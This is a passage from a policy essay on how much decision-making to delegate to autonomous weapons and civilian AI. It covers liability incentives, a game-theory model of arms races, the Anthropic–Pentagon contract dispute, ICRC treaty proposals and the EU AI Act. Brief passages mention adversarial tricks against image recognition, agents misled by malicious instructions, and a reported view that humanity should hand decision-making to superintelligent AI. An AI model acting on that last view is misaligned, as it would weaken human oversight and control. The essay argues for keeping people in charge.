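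Armed forces have a good reason to keep detailed results secret. If a published report showed that a drone mistakes a certain painted sheet for a tank, an enemy could use such sheets as decoys. The Pentagon should still publish how many weapons it has reviewed, how many failed, and how often the deputy secretary granted a waiver, because those figures would not help an enemy make decoys. Inspectors with security clearances can examine the detailed results, as the GAO and the Pentagon's test office already do for other weapons.

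### Who learns from failures

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, partly because its investigators may have to criticise the regulator. The board can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft, and courts can't use its reports as evidence in claims for damages. These limits encourage investigators to focus on causes more than blame.

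Aviation also has a system for reporting mistakes that harmed nobody. Since 1976, pilots and controllers have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, which shares the lessons without naming the people who reported them. People who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

Driverless-car companies have had to report crashes to the federal road-safety regulator since 2021. They must report the most serious within five days and many minor ones monthly. Cruise did not disclose in its reports that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

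Makers of medical devices must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. This rule works better for a pump that stops than for software that misses a disease, because the patient may not get a correct diagnosis for years, and her new doctor may never connect the delay with the software.

No American law requires the armed forces to publish an account each time an autonomous weapon fails. They can choose to, as the British Ministry of Defence did after the loss of the Tornado, but the Pentagon had not published one on Minab by late October.

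The Senate committee's repository would be most useful if it included near misses, because an army may have very few confirmed failures to learn from. But a soldier may not report that she almost let a drone attack a bus if the report goes to the officer who decides on her promotion. The US Air Force already separates confidential safety investigations of its aircraft crashes from inquiries that can lead to punishment. It could treat mistakes by autonomous weapons the same way and send Congress a summary.

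### Who can withdraw a system

After the second 737 MAX crash, China grounded the aircraft within about a day, and many other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash. Each country controls its own airspace, so foreign regulators could act without waiting for the FAA, Boeing's home regulator, to admit a mistake.

The road-safety regulator can order a recall, though companies usually start one themselves. The FDA can also order recalls, and California was able to take Cruise's cars off the road by suspending its permits. These actions lose companies money. Passengers or patients may lose a useful service, but they can normally go back to what they used before.

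Withdrawing a weapon during a war may leave troops without protection, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot could have done in 2003. Armed forces therefore need options narrower than a complete ban, such as disabling a weapon's automatic mode, restricting it to certain areas or restoring the previous version of its software.

Allies have some power to intervene once a system is in use. Gallego warns that a friendly-fire incident could lead a host country to restrict American bases or flights, and that an enemy might provoke such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Suppliers will have less power, because NSPM-11 forbids arrangements that would let a company disable or materially change a system without the government's approval. Courts are unlikely to step in, as the Vincennes case showed.

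That leaves the decision mostly to the officials who approved the weapon and the commanders who depend on it. The directive details how a weapon gains approval but has no procedure for withdrawing it. The overdue update could add one that automatically suspends a mode after it causes an attack on the wrong target, until someone outside the programme has examined the records and agreed that troops can use it again. In an emergency, a senior commander could overrule the suspension but would have to sign a written explanation and send it to Congress.

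## What pushes organisations towards more or less autonomy?

Retesting a system, suspending it or paying someone to watch it costs money. An organisation is more willing to spend that money if it would otherwise have to pay for the system's accidents.

### Who pays for the accidents

Suppose a taxi company could save $20 a trip by removing the human supervisors from its self-driving cars, but the cars would then have five more serious crashes per million trips. If each crash does $5 million worth of harm, the extra harm comes to $25 a trip. A company that had to pay for all of that harm would keep the supervisors, because removing them would lose it $5 a trip, but one that paid for none of it would remove them and gain $20 a trip, even though the extra harm would be the same.

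On these figures, a company keeps the supervisors only if it expects to pay for at least 80% of the harm. Companies may pay less than that, since some victims never sue and others settle for less than they lost. Liability also gives a company a reason to improve its software. If it cut the extra crashes from five per million trips to three, it would reduce the harm to $15 a trip and could remove the supervisors at a profit. An organisation that pays nothing for the harm doesn't have this reason, because it already gets the full saving with the worse software.

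Armed forces are closer to the organisation that pays nothing, because legal immunities protect them from most claims by foreign victims. But they still suffer some of the harm from their machines' mistakes. A missile that hits the wrong target leaves the intended one intact. If it kills friendly troops, the army loses people it has trained and relies on. Civilian deaths can lead to prosecutions, turn allies and voters against a war, and help the enemy recruit. Many officers also care about civilians regardless of how their deaths affect the army. If all this came to $8 of the $25, a purely financial calculation would still favour removing the supervisor, though it probably wouldn't if most of the victims were the army's own soldiers.

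The American record fits this pattern. After Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, the Air Force restricted the batteries while the war was still under way. Nearly eight months after the strike on the school at Minab, the Pentagon had not published its findings. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and the Pentagon may have changed its targeting procedures without announcing it.

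### Speed, jamming and manpower

War also makes it riskier to keep a person involved, because a ship's gun that waits for an officer may fire too late, and a drone that needs its operator fails when jamming cuts the link. Manpower matters as much, since an army that reduced a drone's crew from four people to one could fly four times as many missions with the same soldiers, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month. Using machines also spares armies from having to rescue people. When Iran shot down an American F-15E on 2 April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft, according to CSIS.

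Competition with rivals also pushes militaries towards more autonomy. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement while the United States deliberates. This is a good reason to start experiments early, as CSIS wants the US military to do in its own exercises. It is a weaker reason to skip tests before combat, since an army can also fall behind by fielding weapons its soldiers don't trust.

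### Why rivals delegate even when both would rather not

A simple game shows how two states can end up giving their weapons more autonomy than either wants. Each state either keeps people in control of its weapons or delegates control to machines. Each cell gives state A's payoff, then state B's. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B keeps people in control | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
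| A keeps people in control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A delegates | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does. If B keeps people in control, A gets 4 instead of 3, because its weapons react faster. If B delegates, A gets 2 instead of 1. B faces the same choice, so both delegate and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept people in control. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

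If the weapons are unreliable, a state that delegates alone still gains speed, but it also shoots down some of its own aircraft or starts a fight it didn't want, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5. If B keeps people in control, A now prefers to do the same, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, since neither state gains by abandoning it alone. Mutual delegation is stable too, because if A expects B to delegate, A gets 2 by delegating and only 1 by keeping people in control.

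The outcome therefore depends on what each state believes about the other. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability q, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2q from restraint and 2 + 0.5q from delegating. Restraint is better only if q is above two-thirds. A state that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint will delegate, even though it would prefer that neither did.

Software makes that confidence hard to gain. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether its drones will wait for an operator's approval. A state could also change its drones' settings after inspectors have examined them. Hardware gives only a few clues. A drone without an antenna can't receive an order to stop, but one with an antenna may still be set to attack without approval.

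Rivals also face this choice repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's delegation by delegating too. Under the original payoffs, a state that breaks a mutual restraint gets 4 in the first year and 2 in each later year, instead of 3 every year. Restraint is worthwhile if the state values a payoff next year at least half as much as the same payoff this year. If its rival takes two years to notice, the state gets 4 twice, and this threshold rises from 50% to about 71%. Secrecy therefore weakens the threat of retaliation, as well as trust, by delaying detection.

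Better engineering could weaken restraint too. Once the weapons are reliable enough to raise the lone delegator's payoff above 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. The game is crude, because real states delegate some tasks and not others. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles also threatens a rival much less than a swarm that searches for the rival's soldiers. But the game suggests that states should negotiate limits while the weapons still fail often.

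### A bigger budget and a new command

The Pentagon set up its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group late in 2025 with a budget of $225 million. CSIS reports that the budget request for the 2027 fiscal year was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Congress may grant less, and the figure doesn't measure how much the Pentagon wants to delegate to machines, because people can pilot drones or approve their targets. Still, a much larger fleet would make it harder to find enough people for those jobs.

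On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 4 December for instructing the armed services on robotics careers and 7 January for sending the president a nominee to lead the command. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill also proposes a command for robotics and autonomous systems, according to the Arms Control Association, so the idea has support beyond the Pentagon.

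A separate command would give some officers a career interest in autonomous weapons, much as air forces gave pilots an institution that argued for aircraft. That may be useful where the older services neglect cheap drones in favour of ships and jets. But the command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used against them. That calculation leaves out civilian deaths, so somebody outside the command has to count them.

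### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can push against autonomy too. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) records that Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

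In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put the "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation that day and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

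Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of doubts about their reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), supported using AI for defence and noted that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. But current systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to a passage quoted by Fortune (2026). On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble harmless public data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, and Amodei accepted that a private company can't go on deciding such questions and that Congress should set the limits, according to a second Fortune report (2026).

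The Pentagon objected to a company having a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. He also said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for an exception to its limits. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in an operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. AFPI, a think tank aligned with the president, argues that a company may decline the government's business but can't expect to be embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

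The government's argument is strongest where the armed forces already depend on a product, because replacing it takes months and a dispute could interrupt a mission. A president is also accountable to voters, who cannot remove a company's chief executive. But a limit that both sides know about before signing is more like a manufacturer's warning about the conditions in which its product works than a veto in the middle of an operation. A buyer who disagrees with the limit can choose another supplier.

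### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also said the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

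A month later a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case over a second designation, made under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length. The majority held that the law covers any supplier who can manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever its motives. Anthropic can't alter an installed model, but it shapes each new version through training, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law targets deception and sabotage, not "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's terms.

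Both decisions stand for now because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

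Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, but unpredictability matters to both sides' arguments. Amodei cited it as a reason to keep people in the loop. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, raised it at the May hearing as a reason for the government to worry about Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Officials who fear that a model may behave unexpectedly during an operation have at least as much reason to fear letting it fire weapons.

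The dispute has also shown other suppliers what a refusal may cost. Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other leading AI companies to use their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. One company's refusal can delay a use of AI but won't prevent it if a competitor with a similar model agrees.

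### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

The White House turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy in June. NSPM-11 bars arrangements that let a company prevent the use of an AI system troops depend on, or materially change it without approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can end a contract "for convenience", which doesn't imply that the company did anything wrong, or "for default", which can leave the company paying the extra cost of a replacement. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

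In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring reads this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less clear. A contract can forbid a use without giving the supplier any power to prevent it, and the California court found that Anthropic's limits were of this kind. But few companies will want to risk their government business to test what the memorandum means.

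NSPM-11 also tells agencies to buy from several suppliers, which is reasonable for a government that doesn't want to depend on a single company. But this gives each supplier less bargaining power, so suppliers may keep quiet about weaknesses they know of in their models. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by requiring every supplier to list in writing the uses that its tests don't support. An official who wanted to approve one of those uses anyway would have to sign for the decision.

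### Wages, insurance and permits

Civilian companies also delegate to save on labour. A taxi driver who earns $25 an hour and completes two trips an hour costs $12.50 a trip. A remote assistant on the same wage overseeing 20 cars, each completing two trips an hour, costs about 63 cents a trip. The saving is larger when the cars need help less often, so a company has a financial reason to reduce requests for help, whether or not that is safer.

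Liability restrains a company only if it has enough money to pay damages. A small taxi firm with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that in a crash. If removing the human supervisors from its driverless cars saved $20 a trip but caused five extra crashes per million trips, those crashes would cost the firm at most $5 a trip, so it would remove the supervisors. Compulsory insurance can correct this if the insurer has to cover the full $5 million in damages per crash and charges more for unsupervised cars. The premium would then rise by about $25 a trip, and the firm would keep the supervisors. California requires driverless-car companies to show that they can pay $5 million in damages.

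Insurers can set such premiums accurately only if they know how risky each company is. In 2024 Waymo and the insurance group Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers. The driverless cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. A new company has no such record, so an insurer may charge it too much, or too little if its software is unusually bad.

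The risk of losing a permit can make a crash cost a company far more than the harm it does. Suppose one serious crash in 100 leads a regulator to withdraw a permit worth $1 billion. Each crash then costs the company another $10 million on average, and the average cost of removing the supervisors rises from $25 to $75 a trip. Cruise's loss of its permits shows that regulators do withdraw them. Damage to a company's reputation also adds to the cost of a crash, though the public may blame every driverless car for one company's crash, which harms careful companies too.

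Not every civilian organisation faces these pressures. In this respect, a welfare agency is more like an army than a taxi company. The department that ran Robodebt counted the money it recovered, while the people it wrongly billed bore the cost of its errors for years and had no competing benefit office to turn to.

### When liability delays a safer system

Liability can also keep a safer system off the road, because a company pays for the crashes its cars cause but may earn little from those they prevent. Suppose private drivers cause 20 serious crashes per million trips, each doing $5 million of harm, and their insurance pays only $500,000 per crash. That costs them $10 a trip. A driverless service that causes eight such crashes per million trips and pays for all the harm would pay $40 a trip. The service may never open because its crash costs are four times as high, even though it would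 cause 60% fewer crashes.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation estimated that introducing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands more American lives over several decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The estimate assumes that early crashes wouldn't turn the public against the cars.

The decline of small-aircraft manufacturing in the United States is some evidence that liability can shrink an industry. Manufacturers delivered about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits for much of the decline. In 1994 Congress barred most claims against manufacturers over small aircraft more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed making piston-engined aircraft, which it had stopped doing in 1986. But production never came close to its 1978 level, so fuel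 prices, recessions and a large supply of used aircraft probably mattered too.

Exempting driverless-car companies from liability would be a poor solution, because it would also remove their reason to keep supervisors who are worth their cost. In the example, the safer service is at a disadvantage mainly because human drivers pay for too little of the harm they do. Requiring those drivers to carry more insurance would reduce that disadvantage, though many would object to the cost.

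Another option is a compensation fund, like the one Congress created for vaccine injuries in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Every manufacturer pays for that fund through the same tax, 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A fund for driverless cars would need to charge each company according to its crash record. Under a flat charge, a company that removed its supervisors would save the full $20 a trip and share the cost of the extra crashes with its competitors.

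## Should some decisions never be left to a machine?

Insurers and regulators can give a machine more freedom as its safety record improves. Some critics hold that certain decisions should stay with people however good that record becomes. One way to test their arguments is to imagine a weapon that attacks the wrong target half as often as trained soldiers do. Only objections that would still apply to that weapon can justify a permanent limit, and the rest are reasons to wait for better machines.

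The responsibility gap is a weak reason to ban machines from making some decisions, since somebody still answers for deploying the machine. The other main arguments concern the dignity of the people killed, the unpredictability of the weapon and how easy it becomes to start a war.

### Dignity and mercy

In 2012 the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the right to life protects people from arbitrary killing, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether the circumstances justify it. A program can match someone to a description of a target, but it can't weigh the reasons for sparing him. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made a similar case in a 2013 report that called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. He thought a machine reduces its victims to data and leaves them no hope of mercy. On this view, being killed by a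 machine wrongs even a lawful target who was correctly identified.

George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described an enemy soldier running along a trench while holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature". A weapon set to attack enemy soldiers would have fired, unless an engineer had anticipated such a case.

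The best reply to the dignity argument is that people already kill without considering their victims. A gunner who shells a map reference usually never sees who dies. Defenders of the argument can say that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment, but an officer who launches an autonomous weapon also makes a choice, to kill whoever matches its target profile in a certain area. The officer knows less than the gunner about when and where the weapon will strike, but sometimes knows more about what it will hit.

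The philosopher Susanne Burri compares a machine that kills to a lion, which can't disrespect its prey. The comparison is irrelevant if the disrespect comes from the people who sent the machine.

A harder problem for the dignity argument is that following it could lead to more deaths. If soldiers would kill ten civilians while taking a town and machines would kill five, refusing to use the machines means five more civilians die. It is difficult to explain to their families why the manner of death mattered more. Dignity still counts for something, especially where a soldier might surrender or a human enemy might spare him, but it hardly applies to an attack on an unoccupied radar.

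### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thinks machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It has no life to protect, so it can hold fire when a target's identity is uncertain. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

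Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It would block any attack that the rules did not permit or the mission did not require. But a rule against shooting people who surrender works only if the robot can recognise surrender. Arkin acknowledged such "daunting problems" and supported a moratorium until engineers solved them. Researchers have since tricked image-recognition software into labelling a school bus as an ostrich and a turtle as a rifle.

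A robot's obedience can also be dangerous. Some soldiers refuse an order to massacre civilians, but a robot will carry it out if its government has removed the rules against it. Remotely piloted drones are another way to avoid relying on frightened soldiers. The pilot is in no danger, and an ethical governor could block her unlawful shots without choosing targets itself. This would provide much of the benefit Arkin hopes for while keeping a person who can refuse an order.

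Arkin's case is still a strong answer to anyone who would ban autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes. If the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers with the best available equipment, that reason for a ban would disappear.

### Weapons nobody can predict

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, bases much of its case on unpredictability. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the existing ban on weapons that soldiers can't direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they can't limit. Before activating an autonomous weapon, a commander must judge that every strike it might make would be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. She can't do that if she can't understand, predict and explain the weapon's behaviour, so using it would be "tantamount to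 blind firing".

Artillery shells also scatter unpredictably, and no commander can explain how a young soldier's brain tells a farmer from a fighter. Commanders rely on training and past performance. If realistic trials have shown how often an autonomous weapon errs in similar conditions, an officer can predict its effects about as well as those of artillery. Enough good testing could therefore answer the objection that such a weapon is unpredictable.

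The argument is much stronger against software that keeps learning after launch, because nobody can test the program it will become. It is also strong against some drone swarms, because the drones can affect one another in ways that testing one alone would not reveal.

Paul Scharre predicted in Defense One (2021) that debate would turn to what counts as "unpredictable". The ICRC asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty", but it lists weapons that use machine learning among those likely to fail that standard. A strict reading of "unpredictable" would rule out most drones that use image recognition to choose targets, while a loose one might rule out very little, since the government that wants the weapon would decide whether it understood the weapon well enough.

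### Wars that cost too little

If leaders can fight without risking their own soldiers, they may fight more often. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that American operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" requiring congressional approval, partly because US forces were in little danger and there were no American troops on the ground. Better machines would make this worry more serious, so technical progress would not resolve it.

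If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in each war by 40%, wars would have to become two-thirds more frequent to cancel the gain. Nobody knows how much these weapons would change the deaths per war or the frequency of wars, so even if they made each war less deadly, total deaths could rise or fall.

The reply is that body armour and cruise missiles also make fighting less dangerous for the side using them, and few people want governments to endanger their own soldiers so that leaders will hesitate before going to war. The Libyan campaign itself relied on piloted aircraft, some flown remotely. Cheap autonomous defences might discourage an invasion. Requiring a legislature to approve any use of force, whatever the risk to the country's own troops, would address the problem more directly than banning one kind of weapon.

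### Three proposals for limits

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans both autonomous weapons that target people and those whose users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain how they function and what effects they have. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only in situations without civilians. The treaty would also limit how long these weapons operate, how far they travel and how many attacks they make. Where feasible, a person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off. Otherwise, they would need a way to destroy or disable themselves.

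The limit on targets is sensible because a warship remains a military target after a weapon is launched, whereas a house is a military target only in certain circumstances, such as while soldiers are using it. The ship's gun could meet these conditions, but the quadcopters reportedly sent to hunt soldiers near Bakhmut could not, nor could a drone that picks out a tank at a petrol station.

The ban on targeting people follows the example of the rules on landmines, which explode when a person or vehicle sets them off. States restricted mines in 1980, tightened the rules in 1996, and in 1997 most of them banned mines that people trigger, while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. A critic could say that attacking a tank also kills the people inside. According to a document that the ICRC (2021) cites, the ethical concerns could extend to occupied aircraft, vehicles and buildings. The distinction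 is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a tank is easier to recognise than a combatant and its status can't change from military to civilian during an attack.

The ICRC also points to blinding lasers, which states banned before any army used them in battle. Armies already use autonomous weapons, which makes that precedent less encouraging and mines a closer comparison. Five of Russia's neighbours, including Finland and Poland, have left the mine treaty since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

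In 2021 the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed a general default with exceptions. They distinguish five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a supervisor can stop it.
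5. A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement after launch.

Armies would have to stay at level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Each exception would be an if-then rule about what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a simple enough environment, level 4 supervision would be enough. Level 3 might be enough for targets that planners chose in advance, provided an operator confirms that nothing has changed. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or swarm would count against an exception. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the time and area were so small that the person launching the weapon had in effect chosen the target.

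Unlike the ICRC's proposal, Amoroso and Tamburrini's covers software that recommends targets, which matters because officers may approve its suggestions within seconds. A program that picks a single target for approval would fall below their default level of human control. Requiring an operator to confirm that a planned target hadn't changed might have saved the school at Minab, but only if the operator had to check new evidence.

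The default's weakness is that every exception needs international agreement. One government could block an exception that all the others considered harmless, and armies that already use the weapon would probably ignore the rule.

The United States and Russia hold that existing law is enough, according to Reuters (2026). They have a point, because attacks on civilians and indiscriminate weapons are already illegal. The ICRC itself says that rigorous legal reviews should produce many of the limits it wants. But governments disagree about what the law requires of autonomous weapons, and most conduct their reviews in private. A treaty could settle some of those disagreements before a war.

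The two governments differ over what should supplement the law. The United States promotes voluntary standards, including a 2023 declaration on military AI that more than 50 states, but not Russia, have endorsed. Russia rejects new rules more broadly. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) confirms that Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the subject. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) reports that Russia accepts only the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as a forum for the discussion. The CCW works by consensus, so Russia can block any result there.

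| | ICRC | Amoroso and Tamburrini | Existing law alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles | Allows it where no civilians are present | Allow it once states agree on an exception | Allows it |
| Drone that finds and attacks soldiers without approval | Bans it | Rule it out in almost all cases | Allows it if its user can direct it at soldiers and spare civilians |
| Software that picks a target for an officer to approve | Does not cover it | Require an agreed exception | Allows it, though each attack must be lawful |

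### The November conference

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva worked under a CCW mandate to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what legal form it would take (United Nations, 2025). In August the ICRC (2026) called the group's draft a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as written or in a stronger form.

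The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. The United States and Russia had heavily weakened the report by then, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Türkiye also put on record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to a United Nations transcript.

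The CCW's 128 parties began their review conference on 16 November. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters, but according to Jurist the count includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument.

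Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes how the proposed task changed during the week:

| Time | Proposal on the table |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with new rules "where appropriate" |
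| Around midnight | Agree on "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and neither was kept. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding.

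Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate is a small advance on the old one, since the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements. But any party can still block the text or insist that it remain voluntary.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia would probably stay out, as they did both times. A treaty might still help, since mine casualties fell sharply after the 1997 ban even though neither country joined it. Autonomous weapons would be harder to limit, because the states most likely to stay out are among those developing them fastest.

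### What the EU bans outright

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits some uses of AI whatever the system's accuracy. Among other things, it bans:

- manipulative techniques that cause significant harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
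- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

Most of these bans depend on what a system is used for, so a banned system is still illegal if an official approves each result. The ban on predicting crime is closer to a limit on autonomy, because it doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment already based on facts linked to a crime.

Article 5 also bars police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, with exceptions such as searching for an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack. Police need approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. They may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based on the match alone. These rules resemble the structure Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for weapons, and they are easier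 to operate because a legislature can write the exceptions without every government's consent.

The argument that autonomous weapons make wars easier to start also applies to civilian systems. Under Robodebt, the Australian government pursued far more people than before because automation meant that accusing someone took so little effort. Facial recognition makes surveillance easier in the same way. A system that never misidentified anyone would make it easier for a government to follow every person at a protest, so accuracy doesn't remove the objection.

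The argument from dignity applies less fully to civilian decisions than to weapons. A person who loses a benefit can demand reasons and appeal to a human, which restores some of the consideration the machine didn't give her, while a person killed by a weapon has no such recourse. Dignity therefore requires a permanent ban on machines making a civilian decision mainly when the harm would be complete before anyone could hear an appeal.

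Civilian regulators also worry about unpredictability. The ICRC (2019) noted that standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars set strict requirements for supervision, reliability and operating limits. Regulators still let driverless taxis carry passengers, even though nobody can fully explain each decision the software makes. But regulators can rely on crash records, and armies have nothing comparable, so the same concern about unpredictability can justify forbidding a weapon even if it doesn't rule out a driverless taxi.

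### Agents and governments

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face proposed a broader limit in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They rank agents by how much control people give up to them. The highest level is an agent that can write and run its own code without keeping to limits set by people. They argue that the risks to people increase with each level, because an agent with more freedom can turn one error or malicious instruction into many harmful actions. They recommend agents that remain partly under human control.

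This is good advice for an agent with access to a hospital's records or a company's bank account. As a permanent ban, it has the same problem as the argument from unpredictability, since better agents might reduce the risk. It also has little to do with what an agent can affect. An agent that writes and runs code on an isolated computer may do less harm than a simple program that can send payments. Limiting an agent's permissions seems more useful than limiting its ability to write code, as long as the agent can't change those permissions itself.

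In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued about a much larger transfer of control. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported keeping people in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

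According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction is useful, but a government could gradually cross the line it draws. It might let software draft a budget, then set benefit rates, then decide which neighbourhoods the police patrol. Each of these looks like a task, yet elected officials might go on signing decisions they could no longer examine or realistically reject.

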